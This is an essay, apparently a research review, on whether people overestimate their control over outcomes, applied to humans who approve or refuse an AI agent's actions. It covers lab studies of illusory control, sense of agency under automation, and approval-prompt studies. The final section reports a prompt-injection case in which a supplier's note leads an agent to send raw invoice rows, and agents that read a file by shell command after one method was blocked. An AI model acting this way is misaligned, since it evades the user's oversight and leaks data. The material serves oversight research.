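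Even someone who weighs all four counts correctly can be misled if one kind of trial is rare. If a doctor treats 95 of 100 patients, only five remain for comparison. Four of those five should recover, but if by chance only three do, the doctor's records will show recovery rates of 80% with the medicine and 60% without it, an apparent ΔP of 0.2. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* found that people's false claims of control followed such accidental correlations between their actions and the outcomes they saw. In simulations, sensitivity to these correlations was enough to produce illusions of control, without any further bias.

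### Observers form the illusion too

An older explanation is that people overestimate their control to protect their self-esteem. If so, people who only watch should not have this illusion. *Illusions of causality* describes an early experiment in which the illusion was stronger when the possible cause was the participant's own behaviour. But the experiment's report omits how often participants acted. Involved participants may have acted more often, and so seen more coincidences between their actions and the outcome.

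CORDIS's *The illusion of control* describes experiments in which Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo (2013) separated the two explanations. Active participants went through the records of 100 fictitious patients and decided whether to give each patient a medicine that had no effect. Each observer was paired with an active participant and saw the same sequence of treatments and recoveries, but made no decisions. The more often active participants gave the medicine, the more strongly both they and their paired observers believed that it worked.

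People can therefore form the illusion from the pattern of events alone, without any wish to feel competent. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* treats the illusion of control as a special case of the illusion of causality, in which people see a cause where there is only coincidence. For AI agents, this would mean that modesty does little to protect an overseer from the illusion. A manager who reads a log of approved actions and good results could also overestimate the value of the approvals as much as the person who gave them does.

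### A thousand proposed actions

An invented example shows how an overseer could overestimate her influence on outcomes. An agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. The overseer reads each proposal and refuses 30, including three of the harmful ones. She approves the other 970, and 953 of those (98.2%) go well.

Without her, 980 of the 1,000 actions (98.0%) would have gone well. She reduced the number of harmful actions that ran from 20 to 17, so her real control is 1 − 17/20, or 0.15, if all harms are equally bad. She also blocked 27 harmless actions. She does have some skill, since she caught 3 harmful actions, five times the 0.6 that refusing 30 actions at random would have caught on average.

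The success rate she sees is almost useless for working this out. If she refuses 30 actions but catches a different number of harmful ones, the figures change as follows:

| Harmful actions among the 30 refused | Approved actions that go well | Success rate | Real control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 of 970 | 97.9% | 0 |
| 3 | 953 of 970 | 98.2% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 960 of 970 | 99.0% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 970 of 970 | 100% | 1 |

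As real control goes from 0 to 1, the success rate rises by about two percentage points, which is too small a difference for anyone to detect by impression. Some harm is also hidden in silent defects, which are faults that pass the visible checks and give no outward sign. If ten of the 17 harmful actions she approved are silent defects, 963 of her 970 approved actions, or 99.3%, appear to go well. Her record then looks better than that of an overseer who stops half of all harm but whose misses are all visible.

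To work out how much control she really has, she would have to compare her results with those of the same agent running without her, but that run never happens. The actions she refused would be the closest substitute, but they never ran either, so she won't learn that 27 of them were harmless unless someone investigates. A participant in a light experiment can leave the button alone for a while and watch the light. An overseer who has to answer every prompt never sees what happens without her, so she has no data for the second half of the formula for ΔP.

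Even with both halves of the comparison, ΔP would be hard to interpret here. If "acting" means overseeing the agent, the probability that a proposal causes no harm is 0.983 with her oversight and 0.980 without it, so ΔP is 0.003. A perfect overseer would score only 0.02, because most proposals were harmless anyway. When harm is rare, the proportion of harm prevented is more informative. A signal detection analysis of the same counts can also separate her ability to recognise harm from her general readiness to refuse.

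The example has both conditions that lead people to overestimate their control. Good outcomes are frequent because the agent is mostly reliable, and her approval comes before all 953 of them. If the results of the contingency experiments apply here, she will overestimate how much her approvals contributed, but no one has tested this on this kind of task.

### Does choosing cause the illusion?

Researchers have challenged the illusion of control mainly over Langer's claim that choice produces it. The published record looked favourable for decades, and a 2013 meta-analysis found a mean effect of 0.62 in experiments on the illusion. But an average of published results can be too high if failed experiments tend to remain unpublished. Clark and Wohl describe early experiments in which Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to reproduce Langer's effects with coin tosses and dice. *The illusion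 of the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post, cites four experiments by Kühberger and colleagues (1995) that also failed to replicate the effect of choice. Filippin and Crosetto (2016), who gave participants a financial incentive, found no evidence of the illusion either.

In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) report the largest test of the effect, which they expected to confirm. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants in total and registered their analysis plans in advance. In the first seven, people chose numbers or colours in a lottery or received them at random. Those who chose neither felt more likely to win nor bet more. In two further experiments with identical-looking chocolates, people who chose one expected no more pleasure from it than people who were given one.

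Klusowski and colleagues then checked whether their measures could detect an effect of choice on confidence. In one lottery, all six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, and choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents on average. In another, the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so choosers could pick a better number. There, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20, so choice raised people's confidence when it gave them real control.

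An effect appeared only when participants estimated the probability that their box, out of two, three or four identical ones, held a prize. With three boxes, choosers put it at 35.6% on average and the others at 32.1%. But this difference can arise without choice changing anyone's mind. Suppose that one person in five believes from the start that the middle box has a 50% chance and the others 25% each. If these people choose, they all take the middle box and report 50%. If the computer assigns the boxes, only a third of them get it. With everyone else answering 33.3%, the averages are

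choosers: 0.8 × 33.3 + 0.2 × 50 ≈ 36.7%

non-choosers: 0.8 × 33.3 + 0.2 × (50 + 25 + 25)/3 ≈ 33.3%

These invented numbers give a gap of 3.3 points, close to the real one, even though no one's beliefs have changed. Klusowski and colleagues tested this explanation in their last two experiments by asking some people for their estimates before the choice. Choosing did not raise the probability that people gave to their favourite box. In the final experiment, that probability averaged 38.0% before any selection, 37.3% after people chose a box and 40.6% after they were assigned one.

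Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated that experiment with 3,064 people in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* After choosing one of the three boxes, 22.0% of people gave the boxes unequal chances of holding the prize, despite knowing that it was placed at random. The share was 22.2% after being given a box and 20.7% before choosing or receiving one. People with superstitious beliefs, such as trust in horoscopes, were more likely to make this error.

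Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little, but they wonder whether Klusowski and colleagues are attacking a straw man. Lottery players often choose birthdays because they already think these numbers are special, and choosing lets them act on that belief. On this view, choice is one of several things that can strengthen people's sense that the game involves more than luck. Clark and Wohl offer a reasonable defence of the wider idea, but they give up the claim that made Langer's ticket study famous. However, *Active Involvement, not Illusory Control, increases Risk Taking in a Gambling Game*, a smaller experiment with 100 participants, did find that choice increased illusory control, although people took no greater risks as a result. Klusowski and colleagues did not test involvement, competition or familiarity.

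Langer's work on the order of wins and losses has replicated better. In a coin-tossing study she published with Jane Roth, also in 1975, people who won more at the start rated their ability to predict the coin more highly. Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated this online in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*. *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists their result as successful, though the effect was smaller than expected, and a second attempt as mixed. *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* found instead that people felt most in control when success became more frequent over time. So the order of outcomes seems to matter, but it is unclear whether overseers would overestimate their control more with an agent that starts well than with one that steadily improves.

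### Underestimating control

Experiments in which people have no control can reveal only overestimates, because no one can report less than zero control. *Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) also studied people who had a lot of control. Collins (2016), in a blog post called *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes a task in which participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. The click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People overestimated their control at 0% and 15%, underestimated it at 85% and judged it accurately at 100%.

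Gino and colleagues conclude that people simply make imperfect estimates of their control. Someone who is unsure might combine what they observe with a prior guess somewhere in the middle. With invented weights of 0.6 for the observed control and 0.4 for a prior guess of 0.5, the estimates would be

real control 0.15: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.29

real control 0.85: 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.71

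Both people reason in the same way, but the first overestimates their influence and the second underestimates it. The accurate judgements at 100% do not fit these fixed weights, but when a click never fails, people may have so little doubt that they can ignore their prior guess.

The data in this paper call for caution because Francesca Gino handled all the data files, according to Don Moore's statement on Many Co-Authors, a site where researchers who worked with Gino record where their data came from. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after allegations of academic misconduct and fraud, GBH News reported in *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Moore also states that a preregistered direct replication of the second study largely reproduced the original result. That makes the general finding credible, but the paper's other studies also need preregistered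 direct replications.

If the finding extends to overseers, whether they overestimate or underestimate their control depends on how effective they are. The overseer in the example above, whose real control is 0.15, would probably feel more in control than she is, while one who stopped 85% of harm might feel less in control than she is.

### Settings that do nothing

Some interfaces include controls that have no effect on the outcome. Clark and Wohl give the example of slot machines with a button that stops the spinning reels. The machine has already determined the result when the reels start to spin, but many players feel that they caused a win by stopping the reels. They also describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide. Patients who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas felt less anxious and had fewer symptoms of panic, although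 the dial did nothing.

In 2018, Vaccaro and colleagues tested such "placebo" controls on social media. They gave people a slider that supposedly adjusted the popularity of posts in their Twitter feed but actually shuffled them. These people rated their satisfaction with the feed about one point higher on a seven-point scale than people without a slider did. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. In their main experiment, 762 American adults browsed a feed for one minute with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no setting. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two conditions was about 0.13 points when converted to the same seven-point scale.

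The average is small partly because only 28% of the people who had the placebo slider used it. Among those who did, the estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%, and satisfaction also rose. Using the working slider multiplied this probability by about 1.3, compared with 1.5 for the placebo. The margins of error are wide and overlap, but there is no sign that people felt more in control when the slider worked. Since participants chose whether to use a slider, some of the increase may reflect differences between users and non-users.

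Hsu and colleagues attribute the effect to expectation. People who expect a slider to improve the feed may notice the posts that fit that expectation and overlook those that don't. Clicking alone made little difference, since the button that swapped two threads did not noticeably increase satisfaction. Hsu and colleagues also suggest that the 2018 effect was larger because Vaccaro and colleagues showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider had the real benefit of giving people new posts to read. In the 2025 experiment, people could get more posts by scrolling.

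A smaller follow-up combined data from 123 people using their own Twitter feeds. People with a slider on screen reported more control even if they never touched it, but they were no more satisfied with the feed. Hsu and colleagues suspect that people who never used the slider understood the question about control as asking whether they could change the feed, while those who used it understood the question as asking whether they had. Similarly, an overseer who has never used a stop button could report a lot of control and mean only that the button is there.

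### Clicks that feel deliberate

Madary (2022) argues in *The Illusion of Agency in Human–Computer Interaction* that software can also give people a false sense of control over their own clicks. The argument starts from Donald Norman and Tim Shallice's model of action, in which things we see trigger habitual movements and we use conscious attention to hold back the unsuitable ones. When our attention is elsewhere, we act out of habit, like the man who meant to take off only his shoes but took off his socks as well.

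According to Madary, people feel in control when events are predictable and actions are easy to perform, and interface design guidelines encourage both. Users may therefore feel that they are acting deliberately when they are responding automatically to what appears on the screen. A permission request that always appears in the same place and accepts the same key would be predictable and easy to answer, so an overseer could approve it out of habit and still feel that she had made a decision.

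The argument is plausible, but parts of it rest on weak evidence. No one reported feeling controlled from outside during slips like the one with the socks, and Madary concludes from this that people kept their sense of agency. But they may have had no particular feeling of control at all. To test the claim on overseers, researchers would need to measure separately whether the overseers had read a request and whether they felt they had decided it.

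Madary's illusion is about the decision, but the overseer in the 1,000-action example misjudges her effect on the outcome. She might make every decision deliberately and still catch only three of 20 harmful actions.

### Which versions fit an overseer

Of all these effects, the illusion produced by frequent good outcomes has the best experimental support and most closely matches what an overseer experiences. But an overseer can read a command and work out what it would do, which gives her information that participants in the light experiments lacked. If she refuses a command that would have erased a customer database, she has good evidence that she prevented harm, even without a comparison run. This evidence could make her estimate of her influence more accurate, but it could also inflate it, because each harmful action she recognises and stops is a memorable success, while the ones she misses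 may leave no trace until much later.

Langer's choice effect would be a poor guide to approval prompts even if the later experiments had confirmed it. Her lottery tickets all had the same chance of winning, whereas allowing a command and refusing it lead to different results. The results of Klusowski and colleagues suggest that people respond sensibly to real choices like this when they can see how the options differ. An overseer who cannot tell a harmful command from a harmless one is closer to the lottery player, but even then the experiments give little reason to think that choosing would make her more confident. Any excess confidence would more likely come from the overseer's prior beliefs about the agent or from its run of good results.

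Placebo settings resemble safeguards that turn out not to work, such as the Gemini CLI user's 14 rules against deleting branches. We can't infer how strong an illusion such rules create from the small effect in the 2025 experiment, because its participants browsed for a minute with nothing at stake, and most never touched the slider. A developer who has written 14 rules has put far more effort into them, expecting them to work, and may go months without an event that tests them.

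## How felt control changes when a machine does more of the work

Unlike a lottery player, an overseer works with a partner that often produces the result she wants. Psychologists have studied how such help changes felt control, using autopilots, self-correcting cursors and simulated partners. They set in advance how much of the work each person would do, and measured felt control with ratings, binding or both. None of these experiments measured how much harm people prevented.

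### Automation that takes over steps

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular flying expertise, to supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft blocked the path, someone had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. Each participant worked at four levels of automation:

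| Level | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Second | System | Participant | Participant |
| Third | System | System | Participant |
| Highest | System | System | System |

After nine trials at each level of automation, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. The ratings fell each time the system took over another step. On every trial, participants also estimated the time between when the command was engaged and when a message showed whether it had worked. The real delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. The more the system did, the longer the delay seemed, which Berberian and colleagues interpret as weaker binding. At the shortest delay, the level of automation made no reliable difference to these estimates.

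When participants only pressed the button, their role resembled that of someone answering an approval prompt. They felt less in control than when they did everything themselves, although the aircraft would not turn without the press in either case. Choosing and setting the heading evidently added to their feeling of control. An overseer who approves a plan written by an agent has skipped those steps too, but she can refuse the plan, whereas the participants' job at that point was to engage the heading.

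The ratings and the time estimates agreed closely, with an average within-participant correlation of −0.84. But each correlation rests on only four points, and two series that both change steadily will nearly always correlate strongly. Every participant also experienced all four levels, and Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they feel equally in control in all of them.

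In *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021) avoided this problem by testing 180 participants in separate groups. One group pressed a key to produce a tone whenever they liked, another pressed it after a computer alert, and for the third the computer produced the tone. Participants then reproduced the delay before the tone, which lasted between 1.25 and 2.25 seconds. On average, they made it 29 milliseconds too short when they chose the moment, 31 too long after an alert and 84 too long when the computer acted. The order matches the aircraft experiment, but the differences are small compared with the standard deviations of individual answers, which were nearly 400 milliseconds. Participants also did not rate how much control they felt.

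Participants in this experiment had to remember either two or eight letters while they judged the delay. Remembering eight weakened binding only in the group that responded to alerts. An overseer who answers prompts while doing other work is in a similar position, though a change of a few dozen milliseconds is weak evidence that she would notice a difference.

Drivers also report less control when a car helps them. The review by Wen and colleagues describes a simulator experiment in which the system steered only when the car was leaving the road. Drivers still reported less agency than when they drove unaided, probably because they could easily tell when the system stepped in. The review links a weak sense of agency to slow reactions, and cites an experiment in which people using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency than people controlling their own speed. But braking times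 don't measure how much control drivers felt, and the cruise control users may have been slow because they weren't ready to move a foot to the brake.

### Automation that improves the result

A different kind of help can leave felt control intact or even raise it. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, ran two experiments with 30 people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. Nobody told them that the computer was correcting the cursor, according to a simple rule:

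visible error = (1 − level of automation) × the person's own error

A participant whose joystick position was 30 pixels off would see an error of about 20 pixels at 33% automation and 3 pixels at 90%. At full automation, the cursor followed the centre whatever the participant did. In two other conditions, the computer made the errors larger. After each trial, participants rated their control and performance from 1 to 7.

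The performance ratings rose with automation across the whole range, but the control ratings did not. Ueda and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency grows with automation and declines once automation exceeds 90%. The individual comparisons support a weaker claim, because ratings of control were reliably higher than in manual operation only at 33% automation. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, they did not differ reliably from manual operation, so people felt about as much in control as in manual operation even when the computer removed 90% of their error. At 95% and 100%, the control ratings were lower than in manual operation.

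Whether they overestimated their control depends on how it is measured. Suppose the cursor is 400 pixels from the centre on average when nobody touches the joystick, and within 40 pixels when a person steers by hand.

| Automation | Visible error, joystick untouched | Visible error, person steering | Removed by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 pixels | 40 pixels | 360 pixels (90%) |
| 33% | 268 pixels | 27 pixels | 241 pixels (90%) |
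| 90% | 40 pixels | 4 pixels | 36 pixels (90%) |
| 100% | 0 pixels | 0 pixels | 0 pixels |

At 90% automation, the person's contribution in pixels is a tenth of what it is by hand, but it is the same proportion of the error that would otherwise remain. Measuring real control as the proportion of harm prevented is like using the percentages in the last column, and by that measure people at 90% automation were right to feel no less in control. An overseer behind a classifier may likewise still catch half of what the classifier lets through, but that amounts to very little.

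*The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) used another method to separate people's success at a task from their own contribution to it. Seventeen students used the left and right keys to steer a moving dot into a square, and the dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. On half of the trials, the computer ignored key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square when it was already roughly on course. At the two longer delays, this help got the dot to the square sooner, and the students felt more in control even though some of their key presses did nothing. At 100 milliseconds, the help changed neither their speed nor their ratings of control.

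The students did not know about the help, but Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) later found the same effect in people who did. One could object that the computer ignored only mistakes. A student who pressed the wrong key still wanted the dot to reach the square, so the help made the dot's path fit the student's intention better. People may have felt more in control because the machine did what they meant, which may matter more to them than whether it followed their key presses.

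*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* describes a 2012 experiment in which Coyle and colleagues varied how much a computer assisted people. A low level of assistance supported people's sense of agency, but a high level reduced it, even when it helped them achieve their goals.

### Why the results conflict

These results fit together if felt control depends on both how much people contribute and how well things go. Suppose, purely for illustration, that both run from 0 to 1 and count equally. Someone who does all the work with middling success might then respond to increasing help as follows:

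no help: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

some help: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.80

a lot of help: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55

Felt control rises at first because results improve faster than the person's contribution shrinks. It falls once results have little room left to improve. If automation takes over steps without improving results much, felt control falls from the start, as it did in the aircraft task.

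*Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) reports a preliminary experiment in which people guided a partly automatic robot past obstacles in a video game, with 30%, 50% or 70% of the authority over its movement. How much control they felt depended on both their authority and their performance. Showing them what the automation was about to do made no difference, so displaying an AI agent's plan may not make its overseer feel more in control.

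The tasks also differed in how easily people could notice what the machine was doing. The aircraft participants saw the system do work that had been theirs, while the joystick users kept moving their hands and saw only one cursor. Ueda and colleagues suggest that at low levels of automation, people could not detect the small mismatch between their movements and the cursor, so they relied on how well they seemed to be doing. At 95% automation, the mismatch was too large to miss. They expect people to still feel in control at even higher levels of automation when a machine's response is slow and hard to predict, as with a tanker.

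Felt control also depends on how the machine reaches the result. The driving review describes an experiment with a remotely operated construction machine. Operators performed better and felt about as much in control as in manual operation when the system blended their path with an ideal one, but they felt much less in control when it assisted with the goal instead. Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016), in *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, found something similar with binding. People first learned which tone each of two finger movements produced. Later, their movement also triggered a robot hand, which moved either the same finger or a different one. Binding was stronger for the expected tone than for the unexpected one only if the robot had moved the same finger.

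An AI agent usually receives a goal and decides how to reach it, so an overseer may feel little control over the work even if the result is exactly what she asked for. This is an extrapolation from hand movements to requests, and it doesn't account for the possibility that a good result increases her feeling of control.

### A key press that only makes an object flash

A machine can also raise felt control by responding visibly to an action that has no effect on the outcome. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, tested this with a black circle that slid across a screen. Participants tried to stop it near a goal by pressing a key to brake it. In 90 of the 105 trials in each block, the computer stopped the circle near the goal regardless of the key press, and participants knew that it often did this. After each trial, they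 rated from 0 to 10 to what extent they had stopped the circle themselves.

On half of the automatic trials, the circle flashed white when the participant pressed the key. In the first experiment, with 24 people, the average control rating was 6.08 with the flash and 5.82 without it. A flash at a random moment lowered the average from 5.91 to 5.54, so the flash at the keypress did not raise ratings merely by drawing attention to the circle. In a second experiment with 24 new participants, the flash at the keypress raised the average from 5.07 to 5.51. When a white square appeared above the circle instead, the increase was smaller and not statistically reliable.

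The key press did cause the flash, and people apparently let their control over the flash influence their judgement of the stop. An approve button that lights up, or an agent that immediately prints "Approved", might have the same effect. Both show only that the system registered the click, not whether the overseer's judgement improved the outcome.

However, the effect is small, and it did not appear in a third experiment, in which participants always controlled the brake. Nakashima and Kumada also report that the flash raised ratings most among people whose ratings had dropped most under automation. That correlation is hard to interpret because they calculated both the drop and the gain by subtracting the same rating, the one for automatic trials without a flash. If a person's rating on those trials is low by chance, both figures go up.

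People took a striking amount of credit without the flash, giving themselves average scores between 5 and 6 out of 10 for stops they had not caused. These scores were only about 1.0 to 1.4 points lower than for stops they had caused. The goal and the gradual stop may have contributed, since *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2020) had already linked both to a smaller loss of felt control under automation.

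In the third experiment, the brake took effect 100, 300 or 500 milliseconds after the key press, and the average ratings without a flash were 6.44, 5.55 and 4.11. With the longest delay, people took less credit for stopping the circle themselves than other participants had taken when the computer stopped it. The comparison is rough because it involves different groups, and the longest delay also made it harder to stop near the goal. But agents take much longer than half a second to finish most tasks.

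### Giving an order

An overseer tells an agent what to do, a situation psychologists first studied between people. In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) put participants in pairs. The leader pressed a key to produce a tone, which told the follower to press another key, and that keypress produced a final effect. The study measured binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time, which is used as an indirect measure of felt control. Leaders showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person showed it for the final effect, so by this measure neither felt they had produced it.

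*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a study of orders, *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018). In that study, people had a weaker sense of agency when they carried out an order than when they chose freely what to do. Those who gave the orders also had a weaker sense of agency than when they acted themselves. The person who gives an order and the person who carries it out can therefore both feel less than fully in control of the outcome.

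Didion, Garaialde and Coyle replaced the follower with a computer in two online experiments. In the first, 35 people's data entered the analysis. Each trial ran as follows:

1. The participant pressed a key.
2. A beep sounded 200 to 700 milliseconds later.
3. After another 300 to 700 milliseconds, a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right".
4. A square moved in that direction 200 to 700 milliseconds after that.

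In the specific condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their direction. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random. Participants estimated one of the three intervals on each trial. They judged the interval between their key press and the beep as shorter than it was, which indicates binding. They did not reliably overestimate or underestimate the interval between the beep and the voice, but they overestimated the interval between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction did not change any of these results.

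Didion and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this set-up. The beep came between the person and the computer, and it did not matter where the square went. They removed both in the second experiment, which produced usable data from 47 people. The voice now responded directly to the key press after 300 to 700 milliseconds. A ghost-shaped character then moved left or right after another 200 to 600 milliseconds and won or lost ten points. Participants who could choose the direction chose the winning one 99% of the time.

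This time, there was binding between the key press and the computer's voice. After adjustment for the length of the interval, participants' estimates were 42 milliseconds too short on average. Their estimates of the interval between the voice and the movement were 31 milliseconds too long, but this error was not reliably different from zero. Again, it made no difference whether participants had chosen the direction.

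Who chose the direction made a large difference to participants' considered judgement. Every 18 trials, they rated from 0 to 4 how far they had caused the character to move. They mostly gave high ratings when they had chosen the direction and low ones when the computer had, even if the computer's choice won points. Their press of the space bar started the movement even when the computer chose the direction, so they seem to have based their ratings on whether they determined where the character went. In that respect, their judgement matched their real control, but binding did not differ between the two conditions.

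The evidence that people felt no immediate agency over the outcome is weaker than it looks. To remove the effect of interval length, Didion and colleagues fitted a line to the errors and analysed the residuals, the differences between the errors and the line. These average zero across the whole data set, so if they are negative for one interval, they must be positive for another. The results show that binding was stronger for the first interval than for the last, but they cannot easily show that the last interval had none. The unadjusted errors reportedly followed a similar pattern. But the last interval began with the computer's voice, so the experiments did not test whether people perceived their own key press and the movement as closer together.

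The participants also worked unsupervised on their own computers, and they played games with nothing serious at stake. With samples of 35 or 47 people, a small difference between conditions could have gone undetected. The firmest result, the high ratings after specific commands, comes from commands that the computer carried out exactly. A developer who asks an agent to "fix the failing test" chooses the goal but not the edits, so her request specifies an amount somewhere between pressing the arrow key and pressing the space bar.

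### A partner that might act

Some machines can act without waiting for an order. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) tested how this possibility affects felt control. Participants watched a circle grow and pressed a key to stop it before it turned red. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red. They worked alone in some blocks, while in others a virtual partner called Bobby, represented by a smiling face, could also stop the circle. A program made Bobby act on 30% of trials, and only when the circle was close to its maximum size.

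The analysis included only trials on which the participant acted, so the table's averages for "alone" and "with Bobby" cover only circles that people stopped themselves. Participants rated their control on a scale from 1 to 100. The binding figure is the reproduced delay divided by the real one, so lower numbers mean stronger binding.

| | Rating of control | Reproduced ÷ real delay |
|---|---|---|
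| First experiment (123 people): alone | 68.7 | 0.98 |
| First experiment: with Bobby | 63.5 | 0.91 |
| Second experiment (102 people): alone | 71.6 | 0.89 |
| Second experiment: Bobby only watching | 69.7 | 0.87 |
| Second experiment: with Bobby | 62.0 | 0.84 |

People felt less in control when Bobby could act, but their intentional binding was stronger. Le and colleagues propose that control ratings reflect how people assign responsibility, while binding reflects how strongly people link an action to its effect. They suggest that this link was stronger with Bobby because people could have let him act but chose to act themselves. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) found that binding followed reported agency in pairs of people but not in human-computer pairs.

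The drop in ratings is better established than the change in binding. Statistical support for stronger binding with Bobby was modest, even with both experiments combined. It is also unclear whether Bobby affected binding only when he could act, since binding while he only watched did not differ reliably from either of the other conditions. His ability to intervene clearly mattered for ratings, which fell when he could act but barely changed when he only watched.

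Le and colleagues describe the lower ratings as a diffusion of responsibility, because participants could press the key just as freely in both conditions. But the ratings may also reflect a real difference. If someone working alone did nothing, the circle always turned red, whereas Bobby would have stopped it about three times in ten. A press therefore made less difference on average with him there, and people may have noticed. An overseer who knows that a classifier also checks the agent's commands could give lower ratings for the same good reason.

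### Too much felt control or too little?

In several of these experiments, people felt less in control when a machine did more of the work or could step in, so it would be wrong to assume that everyone who oversees an AI agent overestimates their control. In their review, Pagliari and colleagues call illusions of control commonplace in work with automated systems, but they also cite several studies in which automation reduced the sense of agency.

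But a fall in felt control does not show that people underestimate their control, because their real contribution often fell too. The participants who only pressed the autopilot's button had less to do with the manoeuvre than those who chose the heading, and they reported less control. To find an error, we have to compare the level of felt control with the level of real control. When people in the first Bobby experiment merely watched the circle stop by itself, they rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average. That was much lower than the ratings from people who acted, but still more control than the watchers had.

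Even this comparison works only at the extremes, where people control nothing or everything, because a rating of control doesn't measure the proportion of harm prevented. If an overseer stops 40% of an agent's faults and rates her control at 55 out of 100, we can't tell whether she is too confident.

The experiments suggest that this overseer's felt control should fall when the agent visibly does most of the work, takes minutes over it and chooses its own path. It should rise when the agent responds promptly to her clicks and produces a run of good results. She may even err in both directions at once, feeling detached from each edit while overestimating how many faults her approvals stop. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) points out that the field has concentrated on physical actions and their effects. Much less research has examined the decision whether to allow someone else's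 action, which is most of what an overseer contributes.

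## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

An agent that shows an approval prompt has to wait for the overseer's answer, which seems to give her a lot of control. Her actual control depends on how many harmful actions she refuses. The main experiments on these prompts measure those refusals, and therefore actual control, though participants in one also reported how much control they felt.

### From the proposal to the click

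*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an approval prompt from Codex. The user had asked the agent to replace "hello" with "replaced" in a file one folder above the project. Codex proposed a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word wherever it occurred and searched the file for both words. One option was to run the script and not be asked about that editing command again.

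An overseer who can read shell commands can see which file a script will change and that it keeps no copy of the old version. The script doesn't show her what else the file contains, how many lines will change or which programs rely on it.

Other commands show even less of what they will do. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it allows everything in the script. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, the prompt shows an ordinary build command, while a malicious component of the project reads the user's login key. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line.

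An approval prompt protects the user only if it describes the action accurately, and even an accurate description can omit what makes the action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the prompt shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

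People spend little time on each decision. Participants in an experiment by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16.3 seconds to respond to a conventional prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an average of 142 seconds for 18 prompts, about eight seconds each. In that time, a person can read a short command and compare it with the original request, but can hardly open a script and work out what it does.

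Many people don't read every permission request closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

If the overseer approves an action, it runs just as it would have without her, only later. If she also tells the agent to stop asking, later actions of the same kind run without her seeing them. If she refuses, the action does not run, but the agent may try to get the same result another way. Zhong and colleagues found cases where an agent's software blocked one method of reading a file and the agent then read it with a shell command. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools let users distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling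 out a whole approach.

When people approve an action, the agent does what it would have done without asking, so answering prompts can give them real control only when they refuse. If the findings from the experiments with lights and medicines apply here, people may still feel more in control each time an action they approved turns out well.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands.

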